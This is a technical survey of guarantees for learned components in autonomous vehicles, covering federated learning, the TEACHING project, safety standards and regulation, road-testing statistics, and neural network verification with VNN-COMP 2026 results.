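# Dependability, security and privacy of learning components in autonomous cyber-physical systems

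## Autonomous machines that learn, and what is asked of them

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and acts on the physical world in a continuous loop. Examples include cars with driver assistance, aircraft on autopilot and factory robots. Engineers used to write all of this software by hand, but a growing share now consists of learning components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. This changes what anyone can claim about the machine, because there is no longer a written rule to read for each thing it does. In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, a survey of the field's vocabulary, Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2022) note that behaviour originating in neural networks is difficult to explain, which makes certification difficult in settings where a failure can kill.

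The requirements for learning components come from three fields that developed largely separately. Dependability engineers want a machine that keeps doing its job without hurting anyone. Security engineers assume that someone is trying to make it fail. Privacy researchers worry about the people whose data the machine learns from, who may be harmed even when it works perfectly.

### The control loop and its learned parts

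Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set and slows the car when a slower vehicle is ahead. Many times a second, the system measures the gap and the closing speed, computes an acceleration, and passes it to the engine and brakes. Each action changes the gap and therefore the next measurement. A controller that brakes late has less distance left in which to slow the car, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph does not change the next one.

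Learned parts can be used at several points in this loop. In perception, a network turns a camera image into "vehicle, 30 metres ahead". In prediction, a model estimates whether the car in the next lane is about to cut in. In control, a learned function sets the acceleration directly, or sets a parameter such as the following distance. In occupant monitoring, a model estimates from a camera or a wearable sensor whether the person is attentive, tired or tense.

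Monitoring the occupant adds a second feedback loop, which runs through the person's body. De Caro, Bano and colleagues (2022), in *AI-as-a-Service Toolkit for Human-Centered Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, point out that drivers' perception of the vehicle and its surroundings affects their mental state, so a car that adapts to that state is partly responding to its own behaviour, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. *Multimodal Driver State Modeling through Unsupervised Learning* (2021) describes one driver with an abnormal heart rate and presents the hypothesis that supervising a semi-automated cruise control had stressed the driver, but the study had no record of when the cruise control was on.

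### Learning on the device and across a fleet

An embedded learner runs, and may also train, on the limited hardware of the machine itself. Memory and power are scarce. Bacciu, Akarmazyan and colleagues (2021), in *TEACHING*, chose their model with this in mind. An echo state network is a recurrent neural network, meaning that it carries an internal state from one moment to the next, and most of it never trains. In its basic form, with $u(t)$ for the sensor readings at time $t$, the state $x(t)$ and the output $y(t)$ are

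$$x(t) = f\big(W_{in}\,u(t) + W_r\,x(t-1)\big), \qquad y(t) = W_{out}\,x(t)$$

where $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The designer fills $W_{in}$ and $W_r$ with random numbers and leaves them alone. Training touches only $W_{out}$, and typically amounts to solving a system of linear equations, which a small processor can manage.

Time is also scarce. A braking command has a hard deadline, after which it is useless however well it was computed, and training must not take processor time from control. The car carries no engineer, so if a model drifts after a week of unusual roads, the machine has to operate without help until someone can service it, in a workshop or over the network.

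A single car encounters few situations and few people, so manufacturers have a reason to pool what their cars learn. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning, which does this without collecting the raw data. The paper discusses phones, but with cars as the clients, one round of its algorithm, federated averaging, works as follows.

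1. The server holds the current model parameters $w_t$. It picks a random fraction $C$ of the cars and sends each of them $w_t$.
2. Each selected car $k$ starts from $w_t$ and trains on its own $n_k$ examples. It splits them into batches of size $B$ and makes $E$ passes over them, each time moving the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the prediction error on the batch.
3. The car sends its new parameters $w^k_{t+1}$ to the server. The examples stay in the car.
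4. The server averages what it receives, weighting each car by its number of examples, and the result $w_{t+1}$ starts the next round:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of selected cars and $n_{S_t}$ is the total number of examples they hold. If three cars with 100, 300 and 600 examples return the values 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 for a parameter, its new shared value is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.4. Each car could instead send the difference between its new parameters and $w_t$, which is what "update" usually means, and the new shared value would be the same.

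McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging neural networks works by training pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each network on its own 600 examples. The average of a pair performed poorly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network. This is why every client receives the same $w_t$ at the start of a round. The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a scheme in which each client computes a single step per round.

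McMahan and colleagues did not address clients that never respond or that send corrupted updates, though both matter a good deal for cars. They also acknowledged that users still have to place some trust in the server. They did allow for heterogeneity, the extent to which honest clients' data differ. One driver's commute is a poor sample of all driving, and the best model for that driver's data can be arbitrarily bad for the fleet.

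### Dependability, security and privacy

Most engineers in this area take their definitions from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which Flammini and colleagues call a de facto standard. It defines dependability as the ability to deliver a service that its users can justifiably trust. Since every system fails sometimes, it also gives a second definition that can be used as a test: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

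Dependability has five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service. For example, the cruise control engages when the driver presses the button. Reliability is continuity of correct service, so the cruise control does not shut off halfway down a hill. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, including to the stored parameters of a learned model. Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications. These attributes can conflict. A cruise control that switches itself off at every doubtful reading may be very safe but will rarely be available.

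Failures result from a chain of faults and errors. A fault is the cause of an error, for example a wrong calibration constant in the radar software. It can lie dormant for years until some input activates it and produces an error, which is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to failure, such as a stored gap of 45 metres when the true gap is 30. A failure occurs when the error affects the service the system delivers, so that the service is no longer correct, as when the car does not brake. Many errors never cause a failure, because a fresh reading overwrites them or a second sensor contradicts them. The chain also links components, since a failure of the perception module is an external fault for the controller. A correct command that arrives too late is a timing failure, so the scheme also covers the deadlines of embedded hardware. It covers the absence of an engineer as well.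 Avižienis and colleagues separate fault tolerance, which the system carries out by itself, from maintenance, which needs an outside agent, and they count remote reloading of software as maintenance.

In this vocabulary, the term "failure" can be hard to apply to learned components. A failure is a deviation from the system's function, which is what people intended it to do, and a written specification may describe that function badly or not at all. The intention is clear enough for the gap to the car ahead, but the correct output is much less clear for a model that estimates distress. It is therefore also unclear whether such a model has failed.

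Security adds an adversary who tries to cause a failure or obtain information. Avižienis and colleagues define it as a composite of availability, integrity and confidentiality, each relative to what the system's owners have authorised. Confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure, does not cover privacy, which concerns what anyone, including authorised recipients, can learn about a person from what the system gives out. For example, a manufacturer with permission to receive heart-rate data from its cars could store the data securely and work out from them that a driver has a heart condition. The driver may lose a job or an insurance policy as a result, even though every component worked as specified and no unauthorised party saw anything. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues does not define privacy. Flammini and colleagues treat security as a sub-area of dependability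 but list privacy under "trustworthy AI", next to fairness and accountability.

### One wrong distance, three causes

The car in the earlier example is 30 metres behind another, but its controller uses a distance of 45 metres. Heavy rain may have disturbed the sensor. In the taxonomy, this is a natural external fault, in the same family as a noisy input line.

An attacker may instead have sent the radar a false echo. That fault is external, human-made and malicious, which makes it an attack. Like rain, an attacker can do harm only if the system already has a weakness. Avižienis and colleagues likewise compare an intrusion to a physical disturbance that gets in through missing shielding.

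The last possible cause is the privacy mechanism. The manufacturer trained the distance model across its fleet and added random noise to the updates so that nobody could reconstruct an individual driver's journeys. The noise made the model slightly less accurate, and in an unusual scene the output is 45. This is a deliberate, non-malicious development fault, a class that generally results from trade-offs. The taxonomy attributes such faults to bad decisions, which seems too harsh here because whether the noise was a bad decision depends on how much it protected privacy and how much it reduced accuracy.

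Once the figure of 45 is in memory, the car closes in on the one ahead in all these cases. The cases differ in what would count as evidence of safety. Testers can drive in the rain and measure how often the sensor errs. Error rates from ordinary roads provide little evidence of safety against an attacker, who picks the moment and the place. Engineers know the exact distribution of the privacy noise because they chose it, but tracing its effect through training to a wrong distance in a particular scene is harder.

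Even a correct reading can compromise the driver's privacy. Suppose the car records a gap of 30 metres to the vehicle ahead at 120 km/h and uploads it with the time and location. An insurer who obtains a month of such records can see that this driver follows too closely on the way to work. This exposure involves no fault, error or failure, and a better sensor would make it worse.

### The TEACHING project

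TEACHING, an EU research project, required dependability, security and privacy together in a learning system that was to be distributed, embedded and federated. SWForum lists its dates as January 2020 to June 2023, and AIT, an Austrian research institute, gives a budget of about €3.99 million. The University of Pisa coordinated the project, and its partners included companies such as Thales, Infineon and Marelli. The objective stated in *Computing kit for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the EU's research project database, CORDIS, included two pilots, one in autonomous driving and one in aviation.

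The central idea was to use physiological signals from the occupants as feedback on how they were doing, so that the system could adapt to them. These signals require no effort from anyone, whereas Bacciu and colleagues argued in 2021 that users who have to keep giving feedback typically stop interacting with the system. The project chose distress as the most promising state to monitor, with heart rate and skin conductivity as proxies. Bacciu and colleagues acknowledged that this signal is weak, since such states are subjective and people find it hard to characterise their own.

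The architecture had a computing and communication layer at the bottom, an AI subsystem, and mechanisms for dependability and security alongside. Bacciu, Dazzi and Gotta wrote that AI models "cannot and should not be left alone" on devices in safety-critical uses, and wanted watchdog programs running beside them. A dependability toolkit for application developers was to audit code against the project's guidelines and supply ready-made engineering patterns. For a model that trains while in use, it might run several copies and have them reach a consensus. A security and privacy toolkit was to let developers assign code to a secure enclave (a hardware-protected area of the processor), encrypt communication between components, and mark datasets as sensitive. It might also include anonymisation tools.

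The clearest evidence of how much of this was built is the demonstrator that De Caro and colleagues described in 2022. A volunteer sat in front of CARLA, a driving simulator, with electrodes on two fingers to measure skin conductance. An echo state network, trained beforehand on a public dataset called WESAD, turned the signal into a stress level. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), then chose a conservative, normal or aggressive driving profile, which differed in settings such as maximum speed and acceleration. The full loop from skin conductance to driving style therefore ran in simulation, but the paper does not report whether anybody's stress went down. It also lists four aims for the project and claims to demonstrate all but privacy-aware AI.

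The project claimed more by its end. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers work up to June 2023, lists a public software platform, demonstrations in a car and in an aviation use case, over 65 scientific papers, and a cooperative adaptive cruise control that adjusts to human reactions. It gives no measurements for any of them. A later CORDIS article, *Developing AI that takes human needs into account*, states that the AI adapted continuously to a specific user, but in it the coordinator, Davide Bacciu, calls use in cars a medium- to long-term aspiration.

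The work on dependability and privacy looks thinner. *TEACHING* (Bacciu, Tserpes and colleagues, 2023), a three-page paper from the project's last month, still uses the word "may" to describe the consensus pattern and the anonymisers, in almost the same wording as in 2021. Its conclusion refers to "rigorous proofs of equivalence and trustworthiness", but the paper contains neither. The equivalence presumably refers to the project's earlier result that a fleet can train echo state networks and obtain the same model as central training would. It is unclear what the proof of trustworthiness would be. On this record, the project demonstrated adaptation to the human, at least in a simulator, but the guarantees around it remained mostly design intentions.

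### The running example

A manufacturer might have a large fleet of cars, each with a learned cruise controller. The controller takes in the gap to the vehicle ahead, the closing speed, the car's own speed and a distress score between 0 and 1, and outputs an acceleration. When the score rises, it tends to leave more room and brake more gently. Such a controller can output any acceleration within a range, which makes it harder to check than TEACHING's demonstrator, which only chose among three fixed profiles that an engineer could inspect one at a time.

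An echo state network on the car's own computer estimates the distress score from heart rate and skin conductance. The cars train the network together by federated averaging at night, when they are parked and connected, and the manufacturer runs the server. Work on such estimators has continued since TEACHING, and *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026) examines the subject in real-world automated driving.

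Labels are hard to obtain. McMahan and colleagues thought federated learning best suited to tasks where ordinary use supplies the labels, as when someone types the next word of a message. Occupants do not record their distress as they ride, so the car in the example labels a stretch of road as distressing if the occupant brakes or switches off the cruise control there. This proxy is crude, since people also brake for deer, and a dishonest participant can easily fake it.

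The estimator belongs in the safety analysis, even though it may look like a comfort feature, because its output is an input to the controller. A wrong score is therefore an external fault for the component that operates the brakes, and anyone who can alter the shared model can change following distances in every car that downloads it. The estimator also learns from the most personal data in the vehicle.

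## What counts as a guarantee, and which ones are required

In this field, a guarantee is a falsifiable claim about a system's behaviour that follows from an analysis under stated assumptions. Most problems with guarantees come from those assumptions. For example, a manufacturer could base its claim that a cruise controller keeps a safe distance on a proof about a mathematical model of the car, or on a million miles driven without a crash. Either basis can be sound while the car on the road is unsafe.

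### From a model to a real car

Proofs are about models, and people ride in cars. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the step from one to the other as an implication:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\land\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". On the left, $m$ is the model of the system, $x$ is whatever the engineers fixed at design time, such as training data and calibration logs, and $\hat{G}$ is the property they proved about $m$ and $x$. On the right, $w$ is the real system, $e$ is the environment it operates in, and $G$ is the property people care about. The assumptions $A$ connect the two sides, so they apply to $m$, $x$, $w$ and $e$ together, abbreviated as $u$.

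For the cruise controller, $m$ could be a set of equations for the motion of two cars, including the learned controller, and $\hat{G}$ could be the statement that the gap in those equations never falls below 5 metres. The assumptions might be that the brakes can slow the car by at least 6 m/s², that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², and that the measured distance is within 2 metres of the true one. If these assumptions hold on the road, the real gap also never falls below 5 metres. On ice the brakes cannot deliver 6 m/s², so the proof no longer applies, though the car may still stop in time.

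Li and colleagues require that an assumption be able to either hold or fail. This rules out "the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict. A more useful assumption is that there is no distribution shift, meaning that the data the car encounters follow the same statistical distribution as the data used in design. Engineers can test this, and many statistical guarantees for learned components no longer apply without it.

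To find out which assumptions researchers make, Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance, published from 2014 to 2024. They gave each one one or more subject labels. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the labels. Among the assumptions, 53.8% of the labels concerned modelling, such as the form of the equations or their accuracy, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception together. Perception assumptions also made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, even though a car has to detect an obstacle to brake for it.

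Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare. Those that appeared typically concerned training-time properties, such as a limit on how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. Most papers treated the network as another smooth function in the model. If a guarantee based on such a model later fails, it is hard to tell whether the network caused the failure.

Many safety guarantees also held only from certain starting states. A proof for the cruise controller might hold only for starting gaps of at least 40 metres, so it would not apply just after another car cuts in 8 metres ahead.

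These figures reflect what researchers report in papers, and deployed systems may be better documented. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have counted some assumptions about sensors and networks under their broad "abstraction" label. They left out the literature on security and human interaction, so the 1% share of security guarantees in their sample means little.

### What a guarantee ranges over

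Some guarantees cover every input in a set. One example is the claim that a controller brakes hard enough for every gap between 10 and 150 metres and every closing speed within a stated range. This claim involves no probability, and a single counterexample refutes it. It holds for inputs an attacker picks as well as those traffic produces, provided they lie in the set. Reachability analysis, which computes every state a model can reach, is one way to prove such claims.

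Other guarantees allow failures but limit their probability over a distribution of environments, for example "the probability of a collision in an hour of driving is at most one in ten million." This probability depends on how roads, weather and other drivers vary, so the same car may have a different collision rate in a country with more snow. Such a guarantee does not cover attacks.

Nobody knows the true distribution of driving situations, so engineers estimate from samples, and a sample can be unlucky. This is a separate source of chance. Li and colleagues recommend that papers report both, in a nested form:

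$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \ge 1-\alpha\Big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is over drives, $\Omega$, and the outer one is over the collection of the data, $\mathcal{D}$. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, if the engineers repeated the whole data collection many times, the property would hold on at least 99.9% of drives in at least 95% of the repetitions. The remaining 5% is the chance that the engineers drew a misleading sample, in which case the claim is wrong for every car they sell.

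Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. This privacy guarantee depends on random noise that the manufacturer generates, so it needs no assumptions about roads or drivers, and it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

Cryptographic guarantees usually don't hold against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server the sum of the cars' updates but no single update, can typically be broken by someone able to try every key. It also relies on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. If a manufacturer uses secure aggregation to hide updates before noise has made them private, the privacy of the whole scheme holds only against adversaries with limited computing power.

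### Why two guarantees do not simply add up

Suppose we have proved that the cruise controller never lets the gap fall below 5 metres, as long as every measured distance is within 2 metres of the true one. Suppose we have also tested the distance sensor on a large random sample of readings and found, with 95% confidence, that the error stays within 2 metres in 99.9% of them. These results don't show that the car is 99.9% safe, because the 99.9% is a proportion of individual readings and the proof requires every reading to be accurate.

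The proof, however, holds only if every reading is good. The car takes ten readings a second, or 36,000 an hour, so if 0.1% are bad, it gets about 36 bad readings an hour. The usual upper bound on the probability of at least one bad reading is the sum of the individual probabilities. Over an hour that sum is 36, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

The danger depends on whether the 36 bad readings are scattered over the hour or come in a row, which neither team measured. If they are scattered, they may do no harm, because a good reading follows a tenth of a second later. If they come in a row, for example in the spray behind a lorry, the car has no reliable distance for 3.6 seconds, during which it travels 120 metres at 120 km/h. An attacker who sends false radar echoes could cause such a run of bad readings, and the 99.9% figure would not change, because it describes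 ordinary readings.

One repair is to prove safety under a weaker assumption about the sensor. Li and colleagues cite work by Yang and Ozay on controllers that remain safe if at most $k$ measurements are missing in every window of $m$. A similar proof for bad readings would give the sensor team a better target, the probability that a window contains more than $k$ of them. The controller proof and the sensor result could then be combined, at least for natural disturbances.

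Sometimes a stronger proof about one component removes the need for a guarantee about another. If the proof covers every distress score from 0 to 1, the gap stays above 5 metres whatever the estimator outputs, even if someone has poisoned it or privacy noise has degraded it. A wrong score may make the ride unpleasant, but it will not cause a collision. The controller probably has to be more cautious, since it must be safe even at the least helpful score.

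*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that engineers write such dependencies as contracts between components. A contract for the distance sensor would list the conditions the sensor needs, such as a limit on rain or processing delay, and the error it should achieve under those conditions. When the conditions fail, the sensor would report its output as unknown instead of passing on a number that looks as reliable as any other. However, the paper is a research agenda, and it lists combining different kinds of evidence as an open problem.

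### Why road testing cannot supply the evidence alone

A road test seems to avoid the problem of combining guarantees because it tests the whole car at once. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how much driving such a test would take.

Let $r$ be the probability of a death in any one mile, and assume that miles are independent of one another. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a death is then $(1-r)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, the test has to be long enough that a car with rate $r$ would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it:

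$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Using this rate for $r$ gives 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is also the most favourable case. If one person dies during the test, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it is below some limit, would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. The 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive that far. Less severe events are more common, so they are much easier to study. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

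One objection is that 100 cars is a very small fleet. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, at 25 miles per hour would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Such a fleet drives 625 million miles a year, so it would reach 275 million in a little over five months. This is a good answer to the 400-year figure, but a fleet of that size consists of customers' cars, so the manufacturer gets the evidence only after selling them. With cruise control, a driver is also watching and brakes when the controller does not, so the lack of crashes is partly due to the driver.

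Software updates add a further problem, because the calculation assumes a fixed $r$ and new software may change it. Miles driven with the old version count towards the new one only if the update made nothing relevant worse. That is much harder to believe of a retrained network than of a correction to the radio display, because retraining can alter the network's output for any input.

In the example fleet, the cars retrain the shared distress estimator every night. If the fleet has 100,000 cars that each drive 25 miles a day, each version covers 2.5 million miles before the next one replaces it. A day without a death shows, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below 120 per 100 million miles, which is about 110 times the American average. The manufacturer can combine miles from different versions only by assuming that the estimator's changes do not affect safety, and it would need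 other evidence for that, such as a proof that covers every possible score.

### What standards and law require

Regulators cannot establish a car's safety from mileage alone before it goes on sale, so they have turned to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence can include proofs, simulations, track tests and road data, and the manufacturer should explain why together they are enough. Some of the underlying rules require the system to have a measurable property, but many require only that the manufacturer follow a process.

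The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when electronics malfunction. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver could still control it. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than $10^{-8}$ per hour at level D. For software, including learned controllers, it prescribes development methods but sets no target failure rate.

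ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in cars without any malfunction, such as a working camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. This is the more typical kind of hazard for learned components. The manufacturer has to look for such situations and set acceptance criteria, so the standard requires measurement but does not fix a threshold. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including how to derive their safety requirements and manage their data. It is mostly about process, and as a publicly available specification it has a lower status than a full standard.

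Two UN regulations govern the processes manufacturers use to handle cyberattacks and software updates. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to operate a cybersecurity management system and to assess and treat the risks to each type of vehicle, but it does not set a measurable level of resistance to attack. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a similar management system for software updates, including a way to identify the software in a car and to check whether an update affects anything that an authority has approved. If new parameters for the distress estimator count as an update that affects approved behaviour, the example fleet would have to go through this check every morning, and the procedure probably could not keep up.

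The EU has more specific rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires compliance with both UN regulations for approval. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations, which can in principle be measured. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, and a footnote in the 2022 text gives an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. By the calculation above, demonstrating this rate only by driving would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. The footnote allows other metrics and methods if the manufacturer can show that they lead to the same absence of unreasonable risk.

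The 2022 regulation also contains limits that a tester can check directly. For example, a car that stops itself after a failure should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except in severe cases. Authorities combine such tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, an assessment of whether its simulations are credible, and reports from cars in use. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer could have approved.

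Worldwide rules for automated driving are only now arriving, in two parallel texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page with reports from the UN's vehicle forum, records that members including the EU, China, Japan and the United States established one of them, a Global Technical Regulation, on 24 June 2026. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is still a draft. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month. But a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the draft regulation, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

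Both texts centre on the safety case. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) summarises the required level of safety as at least that of a competent and careful human driver, which manufacturers must demonstrate with a mix of simulation, controlled tests and real-world data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance metric. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained at the forum's March session that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

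It is unclear what death rate a competent and careful driver would have. The American average includes drunk drivers, and 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol, according to a figure Kalra and Paddock cite. Very roughly, removing those crashes would lower the benchmark to 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles and raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 470 million. Guidance on what evidence will satisfy the rules was still a draft in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

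None of this applies to the cruise controller in the example, because a human is still driving. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (CTV News) reports that the new UN framework does not cover assisted driving. The closest text is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver control assistance systems. It would probably apply if the manufacturer combined the cruise control with steering assistance. The rules on cybersecurity and updates apply either way.

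EASA, the European aviation regulator, published non-binding guidance on machine learning in 2024. Much of it describes a process for managing data and training, but EASA also expects applicants to quantify how much worse a model might perform on new data than on its training data. This is a measurable property and a statistical guarantee in the sense above.

The EU AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems, but most of the Act does not apply directly to vehicles and aircraft covered by EU approval laws. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not give a figure.

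### Guarantees for the example fleet

The law thus leaves the manufacturer of the example fleet to choose most of its own technical targets. The following would be a reasonable set.

| Property | Guarantee wanted | Who or what it must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | The gap stays above a minimum for every reading and every distress score in a stated set | Any traffic within the limits of the model, and any score, however wrong |
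| Accurate sensing | More than $k$ bad readings in a window of $m$ have at most a stated probability, with a stated confidence | Rain, spray, dirt and unfamiliar roads; false radar echoes need a separate guarantee |
| Safe override | A safety filter replaces every unsafe command before the braking deadline | Any output of the learned controller |
| Correct execution | The car's processor computes the function that the engineers checked, on time | Rounding, memory faults, overload and tampering with stored parameters |
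| Sound training | A minority of arbitrary updates can move the shared model only a little | Dishonest participants, including groups that cooperate |
| Secrecy of updates | The server learns the sum of the updates and no single update | A curious server with limited computing power |
| Privacy of occupants | Differential privacy, with stated ε and δ, for everything one car contributes | Anyone who obtains the model, whatever else they know |
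| Acceptable overall risk | The rate of deaths is no higher than in comparable manual driving | Everything the fleet meets in use, including its own updates |

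## Proving limits on a learned controller before deployment

The safe distance is the one guarantee on the manufacturer's list that engineers can try to prove before the car is built. Part of that work is checking whether a fixed network $f$ maps every input in a set $X$ to an output in a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs. For the cruise controller, $X$ could contain all inputs in which the gap is 10 to 20 metres, the closing speed is 5 to 10 m/s, the car's own speed is 20 to 40 m/s and the distress score is 0 to 1. $Y$ could be all accelerations below −3 m/s², so that the car always brakes firmly when it is close to the vehicle ahead and getting closer.

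Testing can show that a learned controller exceeds its limits, but it cannot realistically show that the controller never will. Even a grid of 1,000 values for each of the four inputs has a trillion points, and the inputs between those points would remain untested. Verification tools therefore calculate with whole sets of inputs at once.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks that these tools handle use the ReLU function, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The following network has two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

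$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad -1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$$

The property to prove is $y \le 2.5$.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose, because the first neuron reaches 2 only if $x_2 = 1$ and the second only if $x_2 = -1$. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons sharing the same $x_2$.

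Linear relaxation preserves some of this connection by placing a straight line above each ReLU. For $z$ between −2 and 2, the line $(z+2)/2$ rises from 0 to 2 and never falls below $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

$$y \le \frac{(x_1+x_2)+2}{2} + \frac{(x_1-x_2)+2}{2} = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which lowers the bound to 3. That is still above 2.5, so a tool that stops here has to report "unknown" even though the property is true.

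Branch and bound gets rid of the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases according to the sign of a neuron's input:

1. If $x_1+x_2 \le 0$, the first ReLU is 0. The line for the second neuron gives $y \le (x_1-x_2+2)/2 \le 2$, so this case needs no further work.
2. If $x_1+x_2 \ge 0$, the first ReLU equals $x_1+x_2$ exactly. With the line for the second neuron, the bound is $1.5x_1+0.5x_2+1$, which can still reach 3, so this case needs another split.
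3. If $x_1-x_2 \ge 0$ as well, then $y = 2x_1 \le 2$.
4. If $x_1-x_2 \le 0$ instead, then $y = x_1+x_2 \le 2$.

No case exceeds 2, and the input (1, 0) reaches 2, so 2 is the true maximum. Only splitting on both neurons proves $y \le 2.5$.

In larger networks, tools carry such lines from layer to layer, a method called bound propagation. They also need a line below the ReLU, because a later layer may subtract a neuron's output. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the better tools search for the slopes that give the tightest final bound.

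The splits can make the proof slow to compute, because $n$ neurons whose inputs can have either sign give up to $2^n$ cases. For 300 such neurons, that is up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$. In practice, many neurons' inputs keep the same sign over the whole input set, and many cases are settled early, as the first one was above. But no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

There is good reason to doubt that any verifier can be fast on every ReLU network. A benchmark by Edoardo Manino, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, turns 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks. Solving one of these puzzles means assigning true or false to each of $v$ variables so that $c$ conditions, each involving three variables, are all satisfied. The network has one hidden layer of $c+2v$ ReLU neurons.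 Its first output reaches 1 only if the inputs solve the puzzle, and its second output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150, and a tool that runs out of time or reports "unknown" gets nothing. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score proportionally.

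Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances.

| Tool | Place | Score | Instances solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |

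α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, had also come first among the seven tools that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without any splitting. It solved almost half of the instances, but only 544 of its answers were proofs. α,β-CROWN produced 1,982.

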